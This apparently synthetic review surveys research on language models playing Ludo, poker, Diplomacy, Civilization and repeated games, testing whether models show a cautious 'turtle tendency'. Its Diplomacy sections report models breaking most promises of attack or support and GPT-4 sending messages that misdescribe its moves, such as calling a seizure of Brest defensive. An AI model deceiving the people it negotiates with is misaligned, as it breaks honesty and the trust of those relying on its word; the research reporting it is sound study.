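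Haiku comes closest to playing safe, because it also tends to move pieces onto the private path, where nobody can capture them. It did so in 82 per cent of the positions that allowed it, against 13 per cent for the search program. But that path also leads to the finish, so these moves could equally reflect a preference for getting pieces home. The choice between a capture and an ordinary safe square better separates the two explanations, and Haiku chose the capture more often than any other model.

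Some models also changed their moves when the prompt said that an opponent had earlier captured one of their pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its choice in 33 per cent of otherwise identical positions and DeepSeek-Chat in 20 per cent, while the other four models changed theirs in at most 6 per cent. Jain and Kumar tested single positions, not complete games, so their results cannot show whether any of these habits makes a model lose.

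### Texas hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards and combines them with up to five shared ones. Two players must post bets, called the small and big blinds, before they see any shared cards. Everyone then decides whether to fold, match the current bet or raise it.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures two habits in this opening round. Participation is the share of all hands in which a player voluntarily puts in chips, not counting forced bets. Proactiveness is the share of all hands in which the player raises. A player who enters 30 of 100 hands and raises in 10 of those has a Participation of 30 per cent and a Proactiveness of 10 per cent.

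Six models played at six-seat tables, with 1,000 chips each and blinds of 5 and 10. In self-play, copies of one model filled every seat. At mixed tables, each model had one seat. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands in both settings.

In self-play, the three models the researchers call conservative entered about 18 to 23 per cent of hands and raised in about 6 to 15 per cent. GPT-5.4 entered about 45 per cent and raised in about 21 per cent. The last two columns of the table show the average change, in percentage points, each time the researchers raised the big blind in self-play, from 10 chips to 50, then 100, then 200.

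| Model | Self-play profile | Change at mixed tables | Hands won at mixed tables | Participation, per blind increase | Proactiveness, per blind increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most conservative | Both measures fell | 8.1% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Conservative | Not significant | 12.1% | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Conservative | Not significant | 12.9% | −3.9 | −2.5 |
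| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moderate | Not significant | 19.2% | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro | Moderate | Not significant | 18.7% | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Most aggressive | Both measures rose | 30.8% | −2.3 | −3.7 |

The models really did play differently under this one prompt, and most of the differences remained when the opponents changed. The differences also count against the simple explanation that alignment training makes models play cautiously. All six are commercial models of the kind that developers train to be helpful and safe, yet one entered about twice as many hands as the most cautious.

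The models described as "conservative" entered fewer hands than the others, but they were not necessarily too cautious. Good players at six-seat tables fold most of their hands and typically enter about a fifth. GPT-5.4 entered 45 per cent, which may be the result that needs explaining.

GPT-5.4's success at the mixed tables does not settle this. It won 31 per cent of the hands, nearly four times Gemini's share, but a player who enters more hands will usually win more and lose more. Rong and colleagues report the chips each model gained on the hands it won, without its losses on the others, so the figures do not show which models made a profit. They say they did not intend the results as a ranking of skill.

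*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) does report profit, from 5,000 hands among six other models. Gemini 3 Flash won the most, about 32 chips a hand with a big blind of 100, though its results varied widely between tables. Entering more hands did not by itself bring higher returns. The most active model, GPT-5-mini, entered 23.7 per cent of hands, which would have put it near the conservative group in the other study.

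The shifts at mixed tables can be explained without assuming that the models' attitudes changed. Copies of Gemini rarely raise, so a Gemini player among them can often see the shared cards for few chips. At a mixed table, it faces GPT-5.4's raises and has more reason to fold. GPT-5.4 meets opponents who fold more readily than its own copies do, which makes raising more profitable. Their levels of aggression are strategic substitutes, meaning that more aggression from one player gives the other reason to be less aggressive. A model's participation therefore depends partly on its opponents.

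Five of the six models entered fewer hands as the blinds rose, which is also hard to explain as caution. Sample hands in the study begin with 1,000 chips even hundreds of hands into a run, which suggests that the software restored the players' chips before each hand. Over six hands, a player who always folds pays each blind once, an average of 2.5 chips a hand at the lowest level and 50 at the highest. The average loss from always folding therefore rises 20-fold while the most a player can lose in a hand stays the same, so a good player might not have entered fewer hands.

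If a model asked for an action that the rules did not allow at that moment, the poker harness made it call if possible and fold otherwise. Errors could therefore make a model look bolder, whereas in the Diplomacy harness they could make it look more passive.

### From gambles to opponents

No study has shown that a model's preferences in lotteries predict how it plays against opponents. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were in both the St. Petersburg and hold'em studies, but neither study compares a model's bids with its poker play. Even with such a comparison, three models would be too few to establish a link.

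There is reason to doubt that the link would be strong. Many models' bids in the St. Petersburg game did not fit any stable preference, so these models may have little preference to carry over to other games. In Ludo, the same model looked cautious or bold depending on the alternative to the safe square. Play in a contest also depends on beliefs about the other players, which a lottery does not measure. The hold'em profiles give more reason to expect some consistency, but they show it only within one game.

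Small poker games would allow a better test, because researchers can calculate correct play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses two-player games of this sort and presents a system that lets a language model consult a solver, a program that computes equilibrium play. The simplest of these games is Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip.

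In equilibrium, the second player should call a bet with the queen one time in three. If that player always folds the queen instead, the first player does better by bluffing with the jack than by checking. The bluff wins one chip against the queen and loses two against the king, for an average loss of half a chip. Checking loses a whole chip, because the opponent always has the better card. By playing so cautiously, the second player gives away half a chip, on average, each time the first player bluffs with the jack.

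In Kuhn poker, an experimenter can measure how much a player loses by being too cautious, which the hold'em study could not do. An experimenter could ask the same models to choose between a lottery and each of a list of sure amounts, and to play a few thousand hands of Kuhn poker. This would show whether the models that accept smaller sure amounts in place of the lottery also fold the queen too often.

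## Complete games of Diplomacy

Researchers can study caution in Diplomacy by having language models play complete games and counting their orders. The term "turtle tendency" comes from Chan's count of orders in games set in ancient China. Because nobody has solved Diplomacy, researchers cannot calculate how much a player loses by giving a cautious order, as they can in Kuhn poker.

### Seven copies of Claude

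Chan's map covers the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) and has 46 territories, 27 of them supply centres. The seven states start with 19 of the centres, and the other eight are neutral. A state wins by taking 14 centres or, if no state does, by having the most after 20 rounds. Combat follows the rules of Diplomacy with two simplifications. A defeated unit retreats to the first available territory, and a state can build or disband only one unit per round.

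A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6 plays each state, with a persona that Chan drew from historical and philosophical texts. After every game, each copy reviews what happened and writes down lessons. In later games, the software shows each copy up to eight of these lessons before it gives orders. A series of games linked by these lessons forms a campaign.

Chan varied what Han's player read before it moved. In the 11 control games, the player read a general prompt to reflect on its strategy. These games are the baseline for the turtle tendency.

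| State | Centres at start | Strengths in persona | Weaknesses in persona | Control games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu | 4 | Depth, territory | Reform efficiency | 1 |
| Qin | 3 | Attack, reform | Alliance trust | 1 |
| Zhao | 3 | Cavalry, defence | Stability | 2 |
| Qi | 3 | Intelligence, income | Recovery after losses | 0 |
| Yan | 2 | Defence, surprise | Economy, passivity | 7 |
| Wei | 2 | Early game, talent | Exposed geography | 0 |
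| Han | 2 | Adaptability | Smallest, weakest | 0 |

Of the 228 orders Han gave in these games, 44.3 per cent were holds, 45.2 per cent were moves, 6.6 per cent supported its own units and 3.9 per cent supported another state's units. Chan interprets these figures as evidence of an innate bias toward holding position that grows stronger under uncertainty.

Han moved slightly more often than it held. It still held more often than chance would predict, since a player choosing at random between holding and the available moves in the opening position would hold less than one time in five. But random play is a poor standard, and Chan offers no better one.

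The evidence that the habit grows during a game is weak. Han's hold rate rose from 40.5 per cent early in the game to 45.0 per cent late in it. That rise of 4.5 points is smaller than its standard error (a measure of chance variation), which would be about 6.6 points even if the 228 orders were split evenly between the two periods. The share of moves fell by more, from 54.2 to 37.5 per cent, but most of that drop was offset by support orders, which rose from about 5 to 17.5 per cent. Some of those supports may have been defensive, but others may have backed an attack.

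### Han's position, prompt and memories

Han was losing for much of the time that Chan measured. Chan reports that Han defended itself, by holding or supporting its own units, in 46.7 per cent of its orders when it had at least two centres and 55.7 per cent when it had fewer. Together with the overall totals, these percentages imply that Han gave about 106 of its 228 orders with fewer than two centres. A state with one centre can normally keep only one army, which cannot take a defended centre alone. Unless an ally helps or a neighbour leaves a centre empty, holding may be its best order.

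The results of the other states also count against an innate bias. The same model played Chu, which broke into Qin's home territory in 8 of the 11 control games and took an average of 4.4 centres per game directly from Qin. Yan started with two centres, like Han, and won seven times. Chan attributes Yan's success to its defensive posture. If so, defence is a good strategy on this map, at least for a state with Yan's geography. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a general tendency to hold, that tendency should appear in all seven seats once their positions are taken into account, but Chan bases the claim of a bias on Han alone.

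Han's prompt also emphasised defence. Its questions covered, in order, threats to Han's survival, which neighbours were likely to attack, which might be allies, and which territory was most important to "defend or capture". A prompt that started with which centre Han could take next might have produced fewer holds, but Chan did not test one.

The memories also make it hard to call the habit innate. Han never won and was eliminated in 7 of the 11 games, so from the second game on its player could read lessons drawn from its own losses, which may have taught it to be careful. Because these lessons carried over from game to game, the 11 games are not independent trials, and a second campaign might have settled at a different hold rate.

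The best sign of timidity in Chan's data is how little Han grew. Three neutral centres border its capital, Zheng, and all three start empty. Yet Han's peak number of centres averaged only 2.45 across the 11 games, with a range of 2 to 4, so in at least 7 games it never held more than the two it started with. A bold player would surely have tried for a third. Han may have tried and failed, though, since two armies that move to the same territory with equal support block each other. Its opening orders would show whether it stayed at home or was repeatedly blocked by its neighbours.

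The control games show only that one model, in one weak seat and with one prompt, held a little under half the time. Chan says the priority for further work is replication with other models.

### A benchmark with many models

Duffy and colleagues used the standard map of Europe and tested many more models, including large ones such as OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and small ones such as Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters. In their benchmark, the tested model always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves.

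Holds were the most common order among the leading models, followed by moves and then supports. Many models, especially the smaller ones, held more than half the time. The stronger models succeeded more often when they moved, and they used more supports and convoys (orders for a fleet to carry an army across water).

The game software rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders. Even if the harness turned all of these into holds, they would add at most about 14 percentage points to a model's hold rate. A model that held more than half the time must therefore have chosen most of its holds, unless many of its other replies were late or unreadable.

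The models may have held their units because of poor technique rather than an aversion to risk. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen too little Diplomacy strategy in training. Their trouble with support orders fits this explanation. Small models rarely gave such orders and often got them wrong, and even among the top models only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded. A player who cannot coordinate two units cannot take a defended centre, so once the neutral centres are gone, many of its attacks will fail and it will naturally tend to hold.

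Judging by their scores, some models barely expanded. A France that survives to 1925 scores 25 points, one for each year after 1900, plus one for each centre it holds. The lowest score in the published table, 29.4 for Google's Gemma 3 12B, is equivalent to surviving with between four and five centres, after starting with three. Mistral-Small's 31.1 corresponds to about six centres and o3's 41.2 to about 16. These equivalents are rough because the averages also include wins and eliminations. France is an easier position than Han because it has two neutral centres nearby, Spain and Portugal, that most rivals can't quickly reach.

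Negotiation may also hold a strong player back. o3 built large armies but stayed on good terms with the other powers, and Duffy and colleagues wondered whether it was reluctant to attack them. When they ran the benchmark again without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which is well within chance, to 3.1 points. This fits the idea that o3's agreements restrained it, but the researchers tested only two models this way, and Kimi-K2 may have lost more than o3 by being unable to send threats.

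The models' promises show a similar pattern. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the promises that four of the models made as France, in eight games each, and judge whether the models' next orders kept those promises.

| Model | Promises to attack, share broken | Promises of support, share broken | Promises of neutrality, share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 66% | 10% |
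| Kimi-K2 | 62% | 72% | 30% |
| Mistral-Small | 78% | 76% | 23% |

The researchers take this as a sign that models are beginning to grasp how keeping a promise can weaken their position, and that they keep the promises that weaken it little. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise to attack or to support an ally requires a valid order at the right moment. GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that held too often or wrote faulty support orders would produce the same figures without any intention to betray. In Chan's games, Han kept at least 96 per cent of its promises of peace, which is easy for a state with one or two armies that often stay at home.

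### What more aggressive prompts changed

Duffy and colleagues regarded the holds as a fault and tried to reduce them by rewriting the prompt. Because complete games are expensive and their results vary widely, the researchers did some of this work with a method they call Critical State Analysis, which replays a single phase of a game 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This costs about an eightieth as much as playing the same number of full games.

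The researchers had Devstral-Small play all seven powers and used the method to find changes that made more orders succeed. Repeating the list of possible moves in a short summary, explaining support orders with 12 examples, and removing the record of earlier orders all helped. Removing the record helped because the models tended to be influenced by their orders in previous rounds. That tendency could also prolong a defensive spell, since a model shown many of its own earlier holds may keep holding. The researchers measured how often orders succeeded, not whether the models became bolder.

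They also wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. In the first, they told the model to prioritise supporting its own attacks over supporting its allies' moves. In the second, they described nearly every hold as a wasted turn and pointed out that even a failed attack forces the enemy to defend. In the third, they claimed that holding never wins, required the model to name a number of centres it would capture, and called its units "conquistadors, not castle guards".

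| Prompt | Mistral-Small's hold rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.9% |
| Mildly aggressive | 45.8% |
| Encourages risk | 40.8% |
| Openly offensive | 24.1% |

Under the last prompt, 66.1 per cent of Mistral-Small's orders were moves.

The same rewriting gives the best evidence that some of the holds were mistakes. If holding had been the right policy, a prompt that discouraged it should have made the model win less often. Instead, Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with the openly offensive one, and captured nearly twice as many centres. A difference in wins that large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

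Two things weaken this conclusion. First, the offensive prompt also contained more examples of support orders, and Mistral-Small's success rate with those orders rose by 18 per cent under it, so the extra wins may have come from better technique as well as greater boldness. To separate the two, an experimenter could give one group of players the examples and another group the aggressive language. Second, the opponents were mostly small models that defended poorly. An all-out attack that beats Devstral-Small might leave France open to a counterattack from o3.

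### Welfare Diplomacy and the claim of passivity

Most of the games that Mukobi and colleagues report used rules that reward peace. They also ran some games under the standard rules, and those games are a better test of Chan's claim that models trained with human feedback are passive.

GPT-4's behaviour in the standard game gives Chan's claim some support. Mukobi and colleagues write that the level of conflict was very low compared with typical games between people, though they base this on reading a small number of games and give no human figure for comparison. But in those games, GPT-4 often tried to enter occupied territory and proposed attacks on third parties. Its messages made it seem more peaceful than it was. As Germany, it said it would take the French port of Brest and called this a defensive move. As Austria, it told Russia it was leaving a border province to create a demilitarised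 zone, when it was moving the army into Russian territory.

None of this shows that human feedback caused the low level of conflict. To test that, researchers would have to compare a model before and after that training in the standard game. Mukobi and colleagues tested a base version of GPT-4, but under the welfare rules, with slightly different settings and a prompt they had designed for the trained version. Their comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of training on how a model plays to win.

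Their test of how easily a rival could exploit the models is evidence against risk aversion. One or two players behaved peacefully like the rest until the others had ten or fewer units between them, or until three years had passed. These players then switched to a program that had learned standard Diplomacy by trial and error, and started taking centres. In one game, Germany had already seized home centres from England and France when Austria, played by GPT-4, considered whether to disband its last unit. Austria noted that this would invite an attack, called that "a risk I'm willing to take", and disbanded the unit. GPT-4 gave up its armies because it trusted its neighbours, even after one had begun a war, whereas a defensive player would have kept its armies at home for fear of them.

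The program that exploited GPT-4 could also provide the standard of play that these studies lack. An experimenter could give it the positions in which a language model held and record the program's orders, much as Jain and Kumar compared models with a search program in Ludo. The program doesn't negotiate, so the fairest test would use games without messages.

### How models and people negotiate

A player who cannot win allies has good reason to play defensively, because most successful attacks need help. A model's caution might therefore come from how it negotiates. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the use of eight tactics in messages from models and people, including discussing specific moves, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. A language model,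 Qwen3-8B, labelled the messages after the researchers had checked its labels against their own on a sample of 128.

In about 4,000 games between people, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more centres that year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of their variation. Winners also used the tactics more than losers who had the same number of centres. Talking may have helped them win, but a player with a promising attack also has more to discuss.

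Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three models reply to the last message in each. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics. The reasoning version of Llama was furthest from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. All three fell short in offering reassurance and expressing personal thoughts.

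Further training on 18,420 human messages, all from periods in which the sender gained centres, brought the models closer to the human pattern. The reasoning version of Llama, which started furthest from that pattern, shifted the most. But the models wrote only single replies and never gave an order, so it is still unknown whether a model that negotiates more like a successful person would also find the allies it needs for an attack. Researchers could test this in Duffy and colleagues' harness by having each model play France before and after the extra training, and comparing its hold rate, the support it receives from other powers and the centres it gains.

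## Civilisation games

Civilization is a series of computer games in which each player leads a people from ancient times to the space age. Over hundreds of turns, players found cities on empty land, develop them, research technologies and deal with their rivals. Unlike in Diplomacy, a player can keep growing for a long time without taking anything from a rival. But building and fighting compete for the same resources, since a city that spends ten turns training soldiers can't use those turns to build a library.

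A player can win Civilization V by domination (controlling every original capital, directly or through vassals), science (launching a spaceship first), culture (attracting enough tourism to outweigh the other civilisations' culture) or diplomacy (winning election as world leader). If nobody does any of these before the last turn, the player with the highest score wins.

A model that rarely attacks may therefore be following a good plan, so counting attacks is not enough to identify the turtle tendency. A player who founds eight cities, never starts a war and launches a spaceship is peaceful but expansionist, while one who stays in two walled cities as rivals settle the rest of the map fits the turtle tendency.

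### The first attempts

In *Vox Deorum*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found only two earlier attempts to have language models play games of this kind. CivRealm, which Qi, Chen and colleagues released in 2024, uses Freeciv, an open-source remake of Civilization II. Agents trained by trial and error produced too many units, which raised their score quickly but held back their long-term growth. Language models planned somewhat better but struggled with defence, economic balance and crises. Both kinds of agent had trouble surviving a full game. Because the language models struggled to defend themselves, their play is weak evidence of whether they would rather defend or attack.

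The other attempt, *Digital Player* (2025), uses Unciv, a remake of Civilization V. The paper compares several versions of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from a single basic prompt to a system that also simulates the results of actions and reflects on them. As Chen and colleagues point out, conquest was the only way to win under the game's simplified rules, and the model could take only diplomatic actions. The game therefore cannot show whether a model would choose to win peacefully.

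In later work on CivRealm, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGA* that all the language-model agents they used for comparison put too many resources into their armies and neglected their cities, a fault that resembles turtling. They attribute this to planning everything in one reply, because an approaching army then crowds out slow investments such as granaries and marketplaces. Their own agent writes a separate plan for each area, so an emergency can change the military plan without changing the building plan. It had the highest average final score of the six agents and was the only one significantly ahead of all the others in city development.

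If that explanation is right, the software caused much of the overspending, not the model's attitude to risk. But Jin and colleagues also gave their agent a description of nearby threats, regular goals and expert-written prompts, so the separate plans may not be the only cause of the improvement. A large army also does not prove that a player is defensive, because the player may be preparing to attack.

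### How Vox Deorum divides the work

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of survival by having the model choose only the strategy and leaving everything else to the game's built-in computer player. Their system, Vox Deorum, runs on Civilization V with Vox Populi, a fan-made modification that improves that computer player.

Each turn has three stages. First, the software writes a report on progress towards each type of victory, the known players and cities, the armies and recent events. The report also includes the model's previous decisions and the reasons the model gave for them.

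The model then chooses from lists of options. It can pick the next technology to research and the next policy to adopt, and it can adjust 26 diplomatic attitudes, such as boldness, loyalty and bias towards war, on a scale from 0 to 10. It can also set a grand strategy (culture, diplomacy, spaceship or conquest) and supporting economic and military strategies. For example, the economic strategy "EarlyExpansion" gives priority to settlers, the units that found cities. The model can also keep the current settings.

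Finally, the program turns these choices into weights in its calculations. It moves the units, picks targets, decides what each city builds and conducts diplomacy. A strategy called "WinningWars" makes the program more likely to attack, while "EmpireDefenseCritical" makes it concentrate on defending its homeland. The model cannot declare war or propose a treaty itself, and can only make the program more or less likely to do so.

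It can be hard to tell whether a peaceful style of play comes from the model or from the game's own program. In a sample record of turn 12, a model playing Poland was aiming for culture, with "EarlyExpansion" switched on and no military strategy. It kept these settings because it judged that they were working. Poland's bias towards war was also low, at 2 out of 10, but the record attributes that setting to the game's program.

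### The results of 2,327 games

Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete games with four players on a very small map. The built-in program always controlled three of them. It also controlled the fourth in 919 games, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 983 and GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 425. About 97 per cent of the players in each group survived, and the games lasted about 375 turns on average.

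Neither model differed significantly from the built-in program in how often it won or in its score relative to the best player. But judging by the reported significance levels, GPT-OSS-120B's true win rate could be anywhere from about 6.5 percentage points below the program's to about 1 point above it, and GLM-4.6's could be from about 7 points below to about 3.5 above.

The models played quite differently from the built-in program and from each other. The table shows their differences from the program in percentage points, after adjusting for which civilisation each player had.

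| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Domination victories | +31.5 | +7.1 (not significant) |
| Cultural victories | −23.2 | −9.7 (not significant) |
| Time spent aiming for domination | +44.2 | +11.5 |
| Time spent aiming for culture | −3.6 | +15.6 |
| Time spent aiming for diplomacy | −16.2 | −11.9 |
| Time spent aiming for science | −24.5 | −15.2 |
| Adopted the Order ideology | +23.5 | +24.2 |
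| Adopted the Freedom ideology | −36.1 | −30.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B clearly did not play defensively in these games. GLM-4.6 had a more mixed style, spending more time on both conquest and culture. The researchers suggest that both models' preference for Order, a set of policies available late in the game, may be linked to their pursuit of domination. This preference is weaker evidence of warlike play than the choice of conquest itself.

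GPT-OSS-120B changed strategy 34.0 times per 100 turns and GLM-4.6 did so 13.9 times, compared with 51.6 for the program. Keeping to one strategy isn't necessarily cautious, since the strategy may be to invade. The models also sometimes switched to "WinningWars" when they were losing, which hastened their defeat. A player with a strong defensive habit would have been more likely to pull back.

### What the menu and the program contribute

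GPT-OSS-120B spent about 33 percentage points more of its time aiming for domination than GLM-4.6 did, even though both models used the same prompt, lists of options and program to carry out their orders. Most of that gap must come from the models themselves, but some may arise because GPT-OSS-120B had to make its choices one call at a time, while GLM-4.6 could make several at once.

It is harder to say whether either model is warlike in general. In the sample report, from turn 12, the software shows progress towards domination and culture but marks science and diplomacy as unlocking in later eras. GLM-4.6 spent more time than the program on domination and culture and less on science and diplomacy, as we would expect if the report had drawn its attention to the routes already open. The report cannot explain all of GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour, because that model also spent slightly less time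 than the program on culture. An experimenter could measure the report's effect by describing all four routes equally from the first turn.

The military options were also poorly suited to expressing caution. On the same turn, four of the five options mainly increased troop production or the number of attacks. The fifth, "LosingWars", concentrated on protecting territory, but its description recommended it for a player who was losing a war or under severe military pressure. No option was designed for strengthening borders in peacetime.

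The program can also weaken the connection between a model's choice and what happens on the map. If the program attacks only when it calculates that the army is strong enough, a model that chooses conquest with a small army may go years without attacking. The program may also declare war when the model has chosen peace, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not be prepared for such a war.

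### Measuring progress in Civilization V

Two separate benchmarks are called CivBench. In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built one of them on Vox Deorum and ran 307 games with eight players each. They tested GPT-OSS-120B again, along with six other models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen-3.5, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A game usually included several models and two or four copies of the built-in program.

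A game of several hundred turns produces only one winner, so the researchers also measured how well each player was doing during the game. They trained a statistical model to estimate, on each turn, every player's chance of winning the game from 23 features, including technology, population, number of cities and military strength. They averaged these estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compared each player with the strongest one. After adjusting for the civilisations played, they converted the results into Elo ratings, best known from chess, with the built-in program set at 1500.

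Each model played in a "simple" version, which read the full report, and a "briefed" version, which received GPT-OSS-120B's summaries of the cities, armies and events. Four of the versions had ratings from 1491 to 1503, statistically level with the program, and none was reliably better overall. Briefing raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen-3.5's by 75 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99, so a model's strength depended on how it received its information.

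Chen and colleagues also tested how well the program plays with almost no strategist. Their "null agent" chose technologies and policies at random and left the other strategic settings at their defaults. It was rated 1339, below every language model. On the usual Elo scale, a player with that rating would still finish ahead of the full program about 28 per cent of the time. Much of a player's success evidently comes from the program's handling of units and cities, which is another reason not to treat a game result as a measure of the model alone.

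The models' preferred routes to victory varied widely. The percentages in the table show how much of the game a model spent aiming for each type of victory. The four-player games with GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6 come from the earlier study.

| Model | Players | Main aims | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | Domination, 44 points above the built-in program | Warlike |
| GLM-4.6 | 4 | More culture and domination than the built-in program | Mixed |
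| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | Science, 65% (simple) and 78% (briefed) | Peaceful aim |
| GPT-OSS-120B, briefed | 8 | Diplomacy, 52% | Peaceful aim |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | Diplomacy, 27% (simple) and 47% (briefed) | Peaceful aim when briefed |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8 | Culture, 36–42%; domination, 33% | Mixed |

GPT-OSS-120B had nearly opposite preferences in the two studies. The change in the number of players may explain part of this, since conquest requires taking seven rival capitals in an eight-player game and only three in a four-player game. The later study also replaced the named economic and military strategies with 34 numerical settings, and the briefed version read summaries instead of full reports. Evidence from nearly a thousand games that GPT-OSS-120B was warlike by default did not predict how it played in the later study.

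Some habits persisted despite the change in information. Chen and colleagues recorded how often each model switched from one victory target to another, such as from culture to science. These switching patterns had an average correlation of 0.76 between the simple and briefed versions of the same model, compared with 0.07 between different models. This is good evidence that a model has its own strategic style within one set of rules and controls, but not that the style is defensive.

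The peaceful aims in the table don't show that a model was turtling, either. A player with a peaceful aim may still settle half a continent to pay for a spaceship, or conquer a neighbour for its laboratories. The benchmark's numerical settings for expansion, offence and city defence would measure turtling much more directly. The researchers recorded the models' choices for these settings but left their analysis to future work.

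Those numbers could also be misleading, because a model cannot easily tell what an offence setting of 75 will do. The researchers observed that models often made small adjustments and waited to see the effect, which might look timid when the model is only learning how the controls work.

The estimates of winning chances give a rough standard for good play. In the simplest version, players with a larger share of the cities were more likely to win, and players fighting more wars were less likely to. This suggests that growing without too much fighting is good play, at least in these games. It doesn't prove that wars cause defeat, because weak players may also be attacked more often.

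A peaceful plan can also fail because another player has the same one. The simple and briefed versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played in the same games and committed to science in nearly 90 per cent of them. Chen and colleagues argue that the two lowered each other's chances, because only one player can launch the first spaceship. Most models changed their aim only two to six times a game, usually when they were already doing badly. The built-in program changed its aim about 20 times a game.

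### Plans and actions in Civilization VI

In the other benchmark, *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), the model carries out its own plans in Civilization VI instead of handing them to a program. It uses 76 tools to play, moving each unit and choosing what each city builds, and sees only the information it requests. In each of 23 games, one model played against the game's built-in opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each played eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro six and Kimi-K2.5 one.

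The models won three games, all through science. Claude won two and Gemini won one. A model can therefore win peacefully even when it handles every detail. The researchers do not rank the models because there were so few wins.

The study instead measured whether the models looked for important information and carried out their own plans. Each model had the same long playbook of written advice, which included an instruction to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns. The models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed at least 20 turns before the end that a rival was threatening to win, but in eight of them the model didn't check during those last 20 turns.

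The playbook also called for a diary of concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues took 142 of these commitments from 13 games and calculated the percentage that each model carried out within ten turns, counting those partly carried out as half. Claude scored 48 per cent, GPT-5.4 63 per cent and Gemini 66 per cent. Even after 20 turns, the models had done nothing about more than a quarter of the commitments.

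One of the broken commitments was "Found second city". A player that writes this and stays in one city appears to be playing defensively, but its diary shows that it meant to expand. The model may have forgotten, run into difficulty or found a good reason to change its mind, and the score does not show which. None of these explanations implies a preference for staying in one city. The hold rates in Diplomacy come with no such record of intentions, so they may include similar failures.

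Most of the models expanded. By turn 100, Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged 4.67 cities each, Gemini had 4 and Kimi-K2.5 had 3 in its single game. The playbook recommended four or five cities by then and advised a player who was behind to build settlers, so these numbers may not reflect the models' default behaviour. They do show that Claude Opus 4.6, the model for which Chan proposed the turtle tendency, will expand when there is empty land and the instructions favour it.

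Claude and GPT-5.4 also played two games each on a map where only military victory was possible, and lost all four. It is unclear from the losses alone whether the models held back or attacked badly.

A model trying to win peacefully still has to watch the other players. If it is building a spaceship, it has to notice when a rival will finish first, and then speed up its own work or interfere with the rival's. Checking loses no units and exposes no city to attack, so failing to check isn't cautious. Andrews and colleagues did not establish that checking more often would have saved any of the lost games, since a model that saw the threat might still have been too weak or too slow to stop it.

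## Negotiations, economic games and simulated crises

In a civilisation game, a player who avoids fighting can still grow by settling empty land. Negotiations and crises seldom offer such an option, because one side's gain is often the other's loss and each player has to give way, hold out or escalate. A player may give way out of caution, fearing a worse result, but may also do so because the split seems fair or because the other side asked.

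### Repeated games between two players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, gave each player 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got nothing. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, played ten rounds against one another and against simple programs.

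GPT-4 cooperated until the other player defected once, and then never cooperated again. Against a program that defected only in the first of ten rounds, GPT-4 defected in the other nine. This earned it 90 points, compared with 72 if it had cooperated in those rounds. The program ended with 10 points instead of 82.

Even a player who doesn't mind risk has reason to defect, because defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 0). Permanent retaliation therefore isn't necessarily defensive, although a player who defects can never be left with nothing. Fear is also an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 defected in every round even when Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, but it began to forgive when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. It wasn't simply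 maximising its points either, because it earned 80 against a program that always cooperated, when constant defection would have earned 100.

The researchers also tested a game in which the players score only if they make the same choice. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7, and if both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. People often take turns. Against a program that alternated between the two, GPT-4 always chose the option that could earn it 10, so it matched the program in only half the rounds and scored 50 points instead of a possible 85.

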